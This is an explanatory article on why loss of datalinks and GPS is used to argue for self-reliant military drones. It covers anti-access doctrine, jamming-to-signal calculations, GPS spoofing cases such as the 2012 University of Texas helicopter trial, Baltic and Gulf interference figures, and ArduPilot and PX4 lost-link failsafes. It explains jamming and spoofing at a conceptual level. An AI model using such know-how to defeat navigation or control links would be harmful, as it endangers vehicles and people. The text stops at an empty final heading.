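# Loss of communications and GPS as a reason for self-reliant military autonomy

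## Why losing contact with the operator matters

Remote human crews steer most military unmanned vehicles, including aircraft, boats and submarines. They do this by radio, often through a satellite relay, and the vehicles work out their position mainly from GPS, the US satellite navigation system. A capable enemy can interfere with both signals, so defence planners argue that these vehicles need more autonomy to carry on when nobody can reach them.

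A vehicle that carries on without contact has no operator to notice when it is going wrong. It would therefore need a way to estimate, on board, whether it can still do its task acceptably, and a safe action to take when it can't.

### What the distant crew does

"Unmanned" is a slightly misleading word for such a vehicle, because only the aircraft is empty. Haider (2014), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems in Contested Environments*, a study from a NATO-accredited air power centre in Germany, therefore prefers "remotely piloted aircraft system". A pilot and a payload operator work in a ground control station, supported by mission commanders, intelligence analysts and maintainers, and a separate team launches and recovers the aircraft. Radio or satellite connections called datalinks connect the aircraft to its crew. Near the airfield, the link usually runs in a straight line from a ground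 antenna to the aircraft. Farther out it goes by satellite, so the control station can be on another continent. US Air Force crews fly aircraft overseas from bases at home, switch between theatres as weather and missions require, and change shifts in mid-flight. According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report from a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, this arrangement needs only a third of the people and equipment near the fighting that straight-line control would.

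The operator uses the link to send the vehicle commands, such as to turn, climb, fly to a waypoint, point the camera or release a weapon. The vehicle sends back video, other sensor data and telemetry, which is a continuous report of its position, speed, fuel and the condition of its parts. GPS is a separate signal from navigation satellites to a receiver on the vehicle, so an enemy can disrupt either the link or GPS without disrupting the other. However, the position on the operator's map is usually one that the vehicle has computed from GPS and sent down, so false GPS data can make the map wrong even when the link works perfectly.

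The Defense Science Board divides the human work by rank. The operator controls the vehicle's movement, sensors and communications and monitors its status. A section leader plans and replans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander assesses the wider situation and manages contingencies. Most current drones need continuous control by a dedicated pilot and sensor operator, with numerous analysts in support, according to the *CODE* (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) page of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which has completed the programme.

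Suppose a drone's software marks a truck as a missile launcher. The sensor operator zooms in, an analyst says the shape is wrong, and the crew move on. Or suppose the airspeed reading drifts until it no longer fits the engine setting, and the pilot suspects a blocked sensor and brings the aircraft home. Catching errors is nobody's formal job, but it is much of what the crew do, and it includes deciding when to stop.

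There is some evidence that human operators filled a real gap in unmanned systems. The Defense Science Board found many designs brittle, meaning they worked well in situations their designers understood and poorly in new ones. Because the services had rushed unmanned systems into Iraq and Afghanistan, troops used them in ways the developers had not foreseen, and commanders had to add staff to work around the systems' limits. This evidence is indirect, since those limits included poorly designed operator controls as well as software errors. The human check was also never very good. FlightGlobal reported that General Mike Hostage, as head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, complained that drone operators see the world through a "soda straw" and are unaware of anything outside the camera's view.

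### Automation, autonomy and the ways of being out of touch

An automated system follows a rule set in advance. Examples include an autopilot that flies between waypoints and a drone that turns for home after a set number of seconds without a signal. An autonomous system chooses among actions, within limits set by its designer, based on conditions the designer did not list individually. A vehicle that replans its route around a radar it has just detected has some autonomy.

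The line between controlled and autonomous vehicles is blurry in practice. The Defense Science Board defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". This definition applies autonomy to a function rather than to the whole vehicle. The board had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies that sorted machines into "levels of autonomy", and it urged the department to drop the idea, partly because one aircraft can hold its course unaided while it waits for a human to pick the target. If the board is right, losing the link removes whichever functions the designers had left to people, rather than turning a controlled vehicle into an autonomous one. The vehicle's autopilot may still work very well, but nobody can tell it where to go.

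A link can also be lost in different ways, and the terms for them are used loosely. Communications are contested when an enemy is trying to disrupt them, degraded when they work only partly or intermittently, and denied when nobody can use them at all. Only the last two terms describe the state of the link, so a contested link may still work perfectly. Haider notes that atmospheric disturbances can interrupt a link even when no enemy is present.

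Tompkins (2018), an Air Force intelligence officer, searched joint publications and Air Force doctrine for a definition of a "contested, degraded, and operationally limited" environment and found none that set out how to categorise one. The closest, in a tactical manual, described contested operations only as those limited by an adversary's capability or actions. He proposed a graded scale. At the low end, at least one means of contact with headquarters still works; from medium to extreme, contact is lost for increasingly long set periods. He tied these periods to the daily cycle of air orders, and after 72 hours the commander's guidance is out of date. His scale is for the intelligence staff of a flying wing, whereas a drone on final approach can get into trouble within seconds. In both cases, the seriousness of a lost link depends on how long it lasts relative to how soon someone has to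 make a decision.

The cause of the lost contact also matters. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, a 2025 paper by US Army and British defence researchers (Chan, Santry and Hawkins), divides the causes into adversarial, environmental and technical ones, and separates planned breaks from unplanned ones. Commanders can prepare for a planned break, such as a unit going silent to hide or a drone flying behind a known mountain, by delegating authority beforehand. They have no such chance with an unplanned break, and the people affected may not notice it at first. According to the paper, soldiers often don't realise that something is impairing their handheld radios.

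Contact can also be only partly lost. The Mitchell Institute (2025), an air power think tank, describes formations of fighters and drones that have lost their long-range networks but can still communicate with one another over short distances. A drone in that position cannot reach headquarters, but it can still query a pilot a few miles away. DARPA's programme, despite the word "denied" in its name, also kept a person available. Its vehicles were to evaluate their own state and surroundings continuously and send recommendations to a mission supervisor, who would approve or reject them. This scheme suits a low-bandwidth or intermittent link, but it does not specify what the vehicles should do with their self-evaluation when no supervisor can receive it.

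### Anti-access and area denial

The expectation that links will fail comes from the broader defence literature on anti-access and area denial (A2/AD). *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge* (Krepinevich, Watts and Work, 2003) gave what became the standard definitions. Anti-access strategies aim to keep US forces out of a theatre of war altogether. Area-denial strategies aim to take away their freedom of action once they are inside the narrower zone that the enemy controls.

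The worry that an enemy could keep American forces out of a region goes back to the 1990s. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, warned that mass ballistic missile attacks on ports and airfields could make it extremely costly to send forces into a disputed region. Admiral Jay Johnson, the Navy's chief, wrote of an "area-denial threat" in 1997, and a panel set up by Congress concluded that year that the United States must radically alter the way it projects power. By 1999 a Defense Science Board task force thought it plausible that a regional power could build such defences by 2010, even on a tight budget. The abbreviation A2/AD spread in the early 2000s, as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment under Andrew Marshall studied China's military, according to LaGrone (2016), in *CNO Richardson*. The circle of people working on these ideas was fairly small. Krepinevich,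 for example, worked in Marshall's office and sat on the 1997 panel, according to the biography in Krepinevich (2010), *Why AirSea Battle*.

In 2003, Krepinevich and colleagues wrote mostly about missiles, mines, submarines and air defences, and treated radio links as a side matter. They listed GPS jammers as one way an enemy could shelter targets, and attacks on networks as a way to slow the arrival of US troops. They also quoted Paul Wolfowitz, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, who in 2002 named unmanned aircraft among the remedies because longer-range, stealthier and unmanned machines would need fewer vulnerable bases abroad. Unmanned aircraft, however, replace some dependence on foreign airfields with dependence on a datalink. By July 2013, Air & Space Forces Magazine was including "nonkinetic" means, which do damage without missiles or bombs, in anti-access/area denial (A2/AD). Dahm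 (2025) focuses on the link in *Disconnected by Design*, arguing that Air Force plans for entering contested areas still assume well-connected forces, while China's military concentrates on disrupting US combat networks.

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made it easy to assume that drones would stay in contact with their operators. Drones were developed in what NATO calls a permissive environment, where friendly forces expect no interference with their operations. Haider suspects that flying in uncontested airspace harmed the technology's development and left weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. The Defense Science Board had made a similar point two years earlier, noting that most experience had come in "benign threat environments" and telling programme managers to think about jamming. Training didn't help much. Paul Kaminski of the same board recalled that the Air Force first included electronic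 warfare in its Red Flag combat exercises and then decided not to do so again because it "ruined the whole exercise", as DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported. The Pentagon's later *DoD Command, Control, and Communications (C3) Modernization Strategy* concedes that peer competitors have closed the gap in communications, where the United States once had a dominant advantage.

In September 2013 Hostage called the Predator and the Reaper, the two best-known US drones, "useless" in an A2/AD environment because an enemy would promptly shoot them down, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *End of 65 CAPs* (2013) reported. In a theatre like the Pacific, he said, the adversary "is going to have a vote" on whether the United States gets its constant view from above. This is a different problem from a lost link, and better onboard judgement would do little to protect a slow aircraft that radar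 can detect from far away. Popular Science's *No, Drones Are Not 'Useless' In Most Wars* replied that these aircraft were for places where vulnerability hardly mattered, and Metrick (2017), in *Bad Idea*, disputed the conventional view that they were of no use in contested areas.

On 3 October 2016 Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, announced that the Navy would stop using the term A2/AD as a stand-alone label. In *Deconstructing A2AD*, he complained that people used it to mean a keep-out zone, a family of technologies, or a strategy. He gave four reasons for dropping it. First, navies have always fought opponents who try to strike from farther away, so the phenomenon isn't new. Second, "denial" is something an enemy hopes for, but the red arcs on briefing maps make it look like an accomplished fact. A successful attack requires a long chain of events, and a defender can interrupt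 it at any point. Third, the term pushes planners to think from the outside in, when the Navy could fight from inside the defended zone. Fourth, it fixes attention on a problem that people already understand while new ones emerge.

The rest of the Pentagon ignored Richardson, according to *CNO vs A2AD* by Tangredi, a naval strategist who took his side. Robert Work, who co-wrote the 2003 study and was by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, kept using the term A2/AD. In *Is A2/AD Still Useful As Doctrinal Language?*, Poling argued for keeping the term and Askonas argued against it. Meanwhile, it had become part of NATO's vocabulary, as DSIAC's *Demystifying the A2/AD Buzz* describes.

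Richardson's complaint about the term "denial" applies to radio as well. "Denied communications" can suggest a region where no signal ever gets through, but an enemy still has to block a particular radio at a given place and time. The case for self-reliant vehicles requires only that links sometimes fail at moments that matter, not that a whole region be cut off.

### The argument in steps

Defence writing tends to supply this argument in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows.

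1. Vehicles will lose their links. This is an empirical claim. Coffey, Rousseau and Mudge (2018), in *Denied, Degraded, Disrupted*, told US commanders to expect jamming of any system that relies on space. How often a link fails, and for how long, depends on the enemy, the terrain and the radio.

2. While the link is down, the mission or the vehicle's safety still requires decisions. This is partly empirical, since fuel runs low and threats move whether or not anybody is listening. It also depends on a choice, because commanders pick the mission. A drone that photographs a bridge from a fixed route has few decisions to make, and its commander can make some of those before take-off.

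3. The human was also the check on the machine's errors. This is an empirical claim about how crews work with present systems: how many errors they catch, and how many they miss.

4. So the machine must supply that check itself. This is a design choice. Engineers call the capability competence self-assessment, the system's own estimate of how likely it is to do a given task acceptably under present conditions. Whether a machine can produce a trustworthy estimate is an empirical matter. A military could instead buy sturdier links, send vehicles on simpler missions, put a pilot on board, or accept the losses.

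5. The machine must also have somewhere safe to go when the check fails. This, too, is a design choice. The fallback might be to return, loiter, land or shut down. Whether any of these is actually safe at a given spot on a given day is a question of fact.

The claim that a cut-off vehicle needs more autonomy assumes only that links fail and that decisions still have to be made. To conclude that the vehicle must estimate its own competence, one also has to assume that the crew were catching errors that nobody will catch once contact is lost.

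A designer can accept either claim without the other. The maker of a cheap one-way drone might give it a great deal of autonomy and no self-assessment because a failure would matter little, though this would be true only if the drone fails harmlessly. A survey drone might have almost no autonomy but carry a monitor that detects when it is outside its operating envelope and brings it home. The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which its makers designed it to work and showed that it does.

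## How datalinks and GPS are cut off

A vehicle's radio receiver picks up everything on its frequency, including background noise, and can recover a message only if the wanted signal is strong enough compared with the rest. A jammer transmits noise or other signals on that frequency until the wanted signal is too weak by comparison to recover. Jamming doesn't damage the receiver, so the link comes back when the jammer stops or the vehicle moves out of its range.

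### The jamming-to-signal ratio

In open space a radio signal spreads over an ever larger sphere, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. At twice the range, a receiver gets a quarter of the power. If the jammer and the operator's transmitter have antennas of equal gain (equally good at concentrating power towards the receiver), the ratio of jamming to signal is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_T} \times \left(\frac{d_T}{d_J}\right)^2$$

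Here $P_J$ and $P_T$ are the powers of the jammer and the operator's transmitter, and $d_J$ and $d_T$ are their distances from the receiver.

Suppose an operator sends commands with a 1 W transmitter to a drone 10 km away, and a 10 W jammer is 2 km from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power. It is also five times closer, which makes its signal another 25 times stronger at the drone, so the jamming arrives 250 times stronger than the commands. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 250 is about 24 dB.

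Most of the jammer's advantage in this example comes from being closer to the drone than the operator is. This advantage usually grows during a mission, because the drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy. With the operator still 10 km from the drone, the same jammer would match the operator's signal from about 32 km away.

Jamming depends on how far the jammer and the transmitter are from the receiver, and a datalink has a receiver at each end. The drone receives commands, and the ground station receives video. A jammer close to the drone may therefore block the commands, so the crew can't steer the drone even though they still receive its video.

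Real links don't follow the formula exactly, because hills block signals and the ground reflects them. But it still explains fairly well why a modest jammer in the right place can disrupt a well-made radio.

### What a link can win back

The usual defence against jamming is spread spectrum. The sender spreads a message over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs, following a pattern the receiver also has. The receiver uses the pattern to reassemble the message, while jamming that doesn't follow the pattern stays spread out. In one version, frequency hopping, the radio jumps rapidly between channels.

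The gain is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. A link that uses 10 MHz to carry 10,000 bits per second has a gain of about 1,000. In the example above, that would leave the commands four times stronger than the jamming, a thin margin that a well-designed link may be able to use. Compressed video at 2 million bits per second, in the same band and with the same ratio of jamming to signal, would have a gain of only 5, and the jamming would still be 50 times stronger than the video.

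Making a datalink more resistant to jamming lowers its data rate, and video suffers first. A jammed link can still carry an order to return home, which needs little capacity, but may be too slow for the video a crew needs to notice that the drone's software has misidentified a truck as a missile launcher. This matters for the argument about self-reliance because a crew that can still command the drone may be unable to check its software's decisions.

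Directional antennas can resist jamming without lowering the data rate, by strengthening reception from the operator's direction or weakening it from the jammer's. According to the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), arrays of about nine elements could already cancel jammers in this way, and developers were working on much larger ones moulded into a vehicle's skin. Directional antennas need more space, weight, power and cooling, however, all of which are limited on a small aircraft.

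A relay instead shortens the distance each signal has to travel. But a relay that receives and forwards on a single channel must split its time between the two, which roughly halves the data rate, and any relay adds another point of failure. Relays can also be slow to set up. According to the roadmap, the relay infrastructure for drone sensor traffic in Afghanistan took more than a year to build and deploy.

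The table applies each remedy separately to the example. The antenna's hundredfold reduction is an illustrative figure.

| Change to the example | Jamming-to-signal ratio | In decibels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 24 | |
| Operator transmits 10 W instead of 1 W | 25 | 14 | Power, and a signal that is easier for the enemy to find |
| 1 W relay placed 2 km from the drone | 10 | 10 | Another vehicle or mast, and often half the data rate |
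| Antenna weakens the jammer a hundredfold | 2.5 | 4 | Size, weight and power |
| Spread spectrum with a gain of 1,000 | 0.25 | −6 | Data rate |

Designers can combine these remedies, and they can also use lasers instead of radio. Laser links are hard to jam because their beams are so narrow. In a DARPA programme that the roadmap describes, two aircraft more than 200 km apart exchanged at least 3 billion bits per second by laser. However, the atmosphere absorbs laser light, and it is difficult to keep the beam on a moving vehicle.

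Small drones tend to get the least of this protection. In 2014 the smallest terminal for the US military's standard datalink suited vehicles down to roughly 30 lb (14 kg), and the services could seek waivers for anything lighter. Even for the standard link, stronger resistance to jamming was still a planned upgrade. These details are more than a decade old, but size and weight are still constraints.

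### Losses with no enemy involved

Drones also lose their links even when nobody is attacking them. A direct radio link between a drone and its ground station needs a fairly clear line between the antennas, so a ridge, a building or the curve of the Earth can break it. Over flat ground, a control antenna 10 m high can reach a drone flying at 100 m out to a little over 50 km. If the drone drops to 10 m, the limit is about 26 km.

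The Earth's curve can also protect a low-flying drone from a distant jammer. An Estonian air traffic controller explained in ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions* that interference from Russia doesn't reach Tallinn Airport because it travels in straight lines and passes overhead. The farther away the source, the higher an aircraft has to be before the interference affects it. A drone that descends to escape jamming may therefore drop out of its operator's line of sight.

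Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals, including GPS, within a very short distance, so a submerged vehicle has to surface or communicate by sound, which carries little data. The US Department of Defense described a planned fleet of 150 underwater sensing vehicles that could work alone for up to six months. These vehicles would normally be out of contact, so they would need autonomy even when no enemy is interfering with their signals. Unmanned boats, by contrast, have to send a live picture to a human watchkeeper for safety and to comply with collision rules. Sending that picture takes a lot of bandwidth.

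Satellite links reach over the horizon, but only where the supporting network exists. In 2014, most US infrastructure for unmanned systems was set up for the Middle East and could not support operations elsewhere. Forces also compete with one another and with civilian users for frequencies, and a host country may refuse permission to use the ones a drone's radio needs. A powerful friendly transmitter nearby can also keep a receiver from picking up its signal.

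In many of these cases, a drone can't identify the cause from the loss of signal alone, because its receiver stops getting valid commands whether the link is jammed or blocked by a hill.

### Why GPS is weaker still

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, according to ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, a watt sent from there arrives four million times weaker than a watt sent from 10 km away. Stronger transmitters and antennas pointed at the Earth make up some of the difference, but the signal is still weaker than the receiver's own internal noise when it reaches the ground.

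A receiver can use the GPS signal only because it is an extreme form of spread-spectrum signal. The basic civil signal spreads a message of 50 bits per second over about 1 MHz, for a gain of around 20,000. A datalink under attack could lower its data rate to resist jamming, but GPS already uses a very low rate. The crew also cannot bring the satellite closer. Their main options are better antennas and filters on the vehicle, and a second way of navigating.

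Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, told ERR News that Russia allegedly runs a large network of small jammers across the border, some on mobile phone masts, each covering a radius of about 25 km. He said their main purpose is to protect sites inside Russia from drones. In *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026), Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, likewise called GPS interference an "easy, straightforward shield" against drone attack. If they are right, an attacking drone will probably lose GPS as it nears a site worth defending.

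### Spoofing

Jamming hides the real signal. Spoofing replaces it with a false one that the receiver accepts, so the receiver still produces positions, but they are wrong.

Civil GPS is vulnerable to spoofing because its signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, so a receiver can't verify where a signal came from, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* explains. Military GPS signals are encrypted and much harder to fake. Encryption alone doesn't prevent meaconing, however, because the attacker records genuine satellite signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay.

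Spoofing is worse than jamming for an unsupervised machine. A jammed receiver usually stops reporting a position, which software can treat as a fault and switch to another source. A spoofed receiver may still report a good signal and high confidence in its position, so nothing triggers the switch. Three Polish specialists identify drones and autonomous systems as especially exposed for this reason, in a report summarised in Spider's Web's *Nowa fala ataków na sygnał GPS w Polsce* (2026).

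Spoofing also makes it harder for a vehicle to assess its own competence. A monitor that relies on the GPS receiver's own health indicators to judge the vehicle's position will give a high score when it should give a low one. The monitor needs independent evidence, such as data from a camera or motion sensors, and must be able to act when that evidence disagrees with the receiver.

Some spoofing is easy to catch. Hunt reports that when the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, navigation systems on ships in the region showed the ships at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. A simple check that ships stay on water, or don't jump many miles in a second, would flag such errors. A false position that starts at the true one and drifts away slowly is much harder to catch.

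### The University of Texas trial

In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin tried that gradual kind of spoofing on a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the US Department of Homeland Security had invited them. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe the test in *Drone Hack*, and Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) later wrote up the work in a robotics journal as *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*.

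The target was a Hornet Mini, a helicopter about five feet (1.5 m) long that weighs about 10 lb (4.5 kg) and is similar to those police use. The university owned it and had not modified it. Its software combined civil GPS with an altimeter, a magnetic compass and motion sensors. The operator told it to hover about 60 feet (18 m) up, roughly 620 m from the spoofing transmitter, and a safety pilot stood ready to take over.

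The team first sent false GPS signals that closely matched the real ones, so the receiver switched to them without any obvious sign of trouble. They then made the false position drift. The autopilot was set to hold the helicopter still, so it flew in the opposite direction to cancel the apparent movement. In tests at White Sands and at the university, the team gained short-term control of the helicopter in all three dimensions.

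GPS spoofing deceived the Hornet Mini about whether it was climbing, even though the helicopter took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height. The software still used vertical speed from GPS to predict where the helicopter would be next. False readings of a climb corrupted that prediction, and in the last three demonstrations the autopilot drove the helicopter downwards. Spoofing couldn't affect the altimeter, but the altimeter didn't prevent the descent because the software blended the two sources instead of using one to check the other.

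The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the team's takeover of an unmanned helicopter as the first known unequivocal demonstration that GPS spoofing can commandeer an unmanned aircraft. That seems fair, though the conditions helped, since the helicopter was hovering close by and the team knew where it was. Shepard and colleagues stress that crashing a drone by spoofing is fairly easy but steering it precisely is not, because the attacker must know its true position to within metres at every moment and anticipate how its autopilot will react. They also thought a spoofer like theirs was orders of magnitude harder to develop than a jammer.

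They thought no defence against spoofing was foolproof. Power meters can reveal crude attacks but often miss subtle ones. Checks on the shape of the signal can mistake ordinary reflections for spoofing, particularly when the receiver is moving. Antenna-based methods looked promising but added cost and usually hardware. Cryptographic signatures on civil signals were still years away at the time.

They recommended requiring spoof-resistant navigation on civil drones over 18 lb (8 kg) flown non-recreationally in US airspace. A system would pass if it was unaffected by, or detected, each of four standard laboratory attacks. They also wanted drones that detected an attack to be able to fall back on flying without GPS. This is a limited version of the case for self-assessment and fallback, since it concerns civil drones whose operators are still in contact. The weight threshold is odd because it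 would have exempted the 10 lb helicopter they had just captured.

### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011, six months before the trial, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a surveillance drone operated by the CIA. The drone was intact except for minor damage underneath. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its American operators, which put it into an autopilot mode that used GPS alone to return to its base in Afghanistan. He said Iran then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran as it would have at its base.

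Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the aircraft should have been navigating by encrypted military GPS, which would be extremely difficult to spoof. Some experts have suggested that an attacker could have jammed the military signal and faked the civil one, if the designers had programmed the drone to switch to civil GPS when jammed. This is conjecture, since nobody outside the programme has described the drone's software. An ordinary malfunction would also explain an American drone on the ground in Iran. The Texas trial doesn't settle the matter, because briefly pushing a hovering helicopter around is much easier than guiding a jet to a landing.

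Iran's account of the 2011 drone incident became well known partly because it describes a plausible way for a safety feature to fail. In that account, losing the link did no harm by itself, but it triggered the drone's return-home rule, which relied on GPS. Whether or not this happened, anyone who designs such a rule has to consider how the vehicle will navigate home if its GPS is wrong.

### How much interference there is now

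Public figures on interference cover satellite navigation, mostly on civil aircraft and ships. They show how common GPS loss has become near conflicts, but they don't cover military datalinks and so give little indication of how often those fail.

The Baltic has the best official records of GPS interference. Russian jamming affected nearly 123,000 flights there between January and April 2025, according to a report that governments in the region sent to the UN's civil aviation body, summarised in TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. In April, an average of 27.4 per cent of flights experienced interference. Latvia's state air navigation company recorded 26 cases in the country's airspace in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, as BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reports. It recorded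 510 in the first five months of 2026, slightly fewer than in the same period of 2025.

GPS disruption on Poland's coast was worse in 2026. The state telecommunications institute's monitoring station in Gdańsk recorded serious disruption lasting many hours on about 70 per cent of days in May and June. Only 10 per cent of days in May and 13 per cent in June were free of interference, according to Spider's Web's *GPS wariuje nad polskim morzem* (2026). *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast* (Parsonson, 2026) gives 63 per cent of days for August, but that figure covers only the first 19 days, according to TVN24's *Zakłócenia nawigacji satelitarnej coraz częstsze w Trójmieście*. The institute warned drone users that they could suddenly lose both the control link and the ability to hold position. The difference from Latvia's slight fall may arise because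 Gdańsk is close to the Russian territory of Kaliningrad and because its station measures signals from the ground.

GPS outages affect armed forces too. Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku* reports that several German warships briefly lost GPS during an exercise in the Gulf of Gdańsk. It also describes a study by Gdynia Maritime University and the company GPS Patron that recorded jamming lasting up to 20 hours.

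In November 2026 two large waves of interference crossed northern Europe and reached Stockholm. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia for the Stockholm episode, while an analyst attributed it to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. Interference also disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in Finland. The aircraft climbed away, switched to another runway and approach direction, and landed on time. Latvia's aviation regulator says that interference doesn't endanger flights because aircraft can rely on several other systems. Those flights also have pilots and air traffic controllers who can change the plan, while a drone without a link has nobody to do so.

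The public evidence on interference in the Black Sea is descriptive. Michelle Wiese Bockmann of the shipping intelligence firm Windward told Hunt that interference is "endemic" there, as it is in the Baltic and parts of the Middle East. Rzeczpospolita notes that governments rarely publish figures on the problem because many consider the information sensitive for national security.

GPS interference in the Middle East jumped when the Iran war began. Windward, a commercial tracker, counted more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Lloyd's List Intelligence, another tracker, logged 1,735 interference events affecting 655 vessels by 3 March. Each event typically lasted three to four hours. The Hornet Mini can fly for about 20 minutes, so a drone of that kind can't hover until GPS returns. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least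 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* thought that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might have been interfering with signals in addition to Iran, possibly to throw off satellite-guided weapons.

Lee Willcox-Jones of the Satellite Applications Catapult, a British innovation centre, told a UK parliamentary hearing on satellite resilience that jamming hit 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026 (The National, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, 2026). They can't all have been passing through the strait, because UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British naval office that monitors shipping in the region, shows only about 1,450 full transits in both directions between 28 February and 6 August. That count misses ships that had switched off their tracking signals, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.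 The daily figure probably includes ships at anchor or moving about in the wider Gulf, many of them counted again each day.

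## What vehicles do by rule when the link drops

A drone that stops receiving commands usually follows a procedure chosen before take-off. The procedure starts when the drone has received no valid command signal for longer than a set time, a state called lost link. Two open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, publish their rules for each setting, and US accident reports describe a similar sequence on military aircraft.

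### The standard procedure

The ground station sends the vehicle heartbeats, short messages that show the link is working. They typically go out once a second, according to a user in the ArduPilot forum thread *Failsafe Changes*. The autopilot triggers a failsafe if no heartbeat arrives within a set time, which is five seconds by default in ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*. The failsafe stays inactive if no ground station ever connected. Heartbeats also stop when the operator switches the station off or the vehicle travels out of range, as ArduPilot notes for its underwater vehicles, so either can trigger the failsafe.

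The vehicle then waits for the link to come back. Under PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most failsafe rules first put it into a hold for a set number of seconds, while a multicopter hovers or an aeroplane circles. During the hold, the crew can try other antenna settings or another ground station.

If the wait ends without contact, the vehicle carries out the action the operator chose in advance. A common choice is to move to a preset altitude and fly home, either directly or along a stored route. The vehicle may circle there before it lands, and an aeroplane usually needs the operator to have defined a landing approach. Other choices are to land on the spot or to terminate the flight, which shuts off the controllers and may open a parachute. When two rules trigger at once, PX4 takes the more severe action.

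An operator can also set PX4 to ignore a lost link in chosen flight modes, so that a drone on a planned route keeps following it. This is probably the simplest way to make a cut-off drone self-reliant, and it involves no self-assessment.

The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper stores an "emergency mission", a list of waypoints that it flies if it loses the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft. Losing only the downlink, which carries video and telemetry back, doesn't trigger the emergency mission. The crew must keep the list up to date as the aircraft moves.

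In 2012 the Defense Science Board listed automatic return to base on loss of communications, along with automated take-off and landing, among "existing, proven autonomous capabilities that are underutilized". These capabilities had mostly been proven in places without jamming.

### Settings and their costs

Each step has settings that an engineer or operator must choose before anybody knows how the link will fail.

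| Setting | Cost if too low | Cost if too high |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Brief dropouts interrupt the mission | The vehicle keeps following an old command |
| Wait before acting | The crew have no time to reconnect | The vehicle burns fuel, perhaps within the enemy's reach |
| Return altitude | Hills block the path or the radio | More radars and jammers have a clear line to the vehicle |
| Fuel or battery reserve | The vehicle can't reach home | Missions are shorter than they need to be |

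The right timeout depends on what the vehicle is doing when contact ends. If someone is steering by hand, PX4's timeout has to be short, because the drone keeps following the last stick position until the timeout expires. With a one-minute timeout, a drone descending at 2 m/s would drop 120 m. A drone that flies its own route can wait longer, and DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the manual for a longer-range drone, gives a default of 60 seconds.

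Short timeouts cause false alarms on poor links. Suppose interference destroys half of all heartbeats at random. Five in a row would go missing about once a minute on average, triggering a five-second timeout even though the crew could still get commands through by repeating them. A sixty-second timeout would practically never be triggered this way. Real interference tends to come in bursts, which makes long gaps more common than in this example. In *Copter GCS failsafe*, a message to fellow ArduPilot developers, Mackay (2014) worried about another kind of false alarm, in which somebody disconnects the telemetry link on purpose and the aircraft unexpectedly returns or lands.

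The altitude trade-off comes from the line-of-sight geometry that limits any direct radio link. Over flat ground, a drone that climbs from 100 m to 300 m extends its range to a control antenna 10 m high from a little over 50 km to about 84 km. The climb also brings it into view of any jammer within 84 km whose antenna is 10 m high.

The fuel reserve depends on distance and wind. A drone 20 km from home that flies at 20 m/s needs about 17 minutes to return in still air, but about 33 minutes against a 10 m/s headwind. A fixed battery threshold takes no account of this. PX4 therefore has a "distance-aware" rule, which triggers a return when

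$$T_{\text{left}} \le k \, T_{\text{home}} + m$$

where $T_{\text{left}}$ is the estimated flight time left in the battery, $T_{\text{home}}$ is the estimated time needed to get home and land, and $k$ and $m$ are safety margins that the operator sets. This is a small piece of self-assessment. The rule never triggers if the autopilot has no estimate of the remaining flight time, which can happen simply because nobody entered the battery's capacity.

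A direct route home saves fuel but may cross defended ground, while a detour uses more fuel and can become outdated as the enemy moves.

An automatic return also gives the enemy an easy way to end a mission. If a jammer blocks the link for longer than the timeout and the wait combined, the drone leaves by itself. Setting the drone to continue removes this weakness, but then nobody checks its decisions while the link is down.

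### Three drones that didn't return

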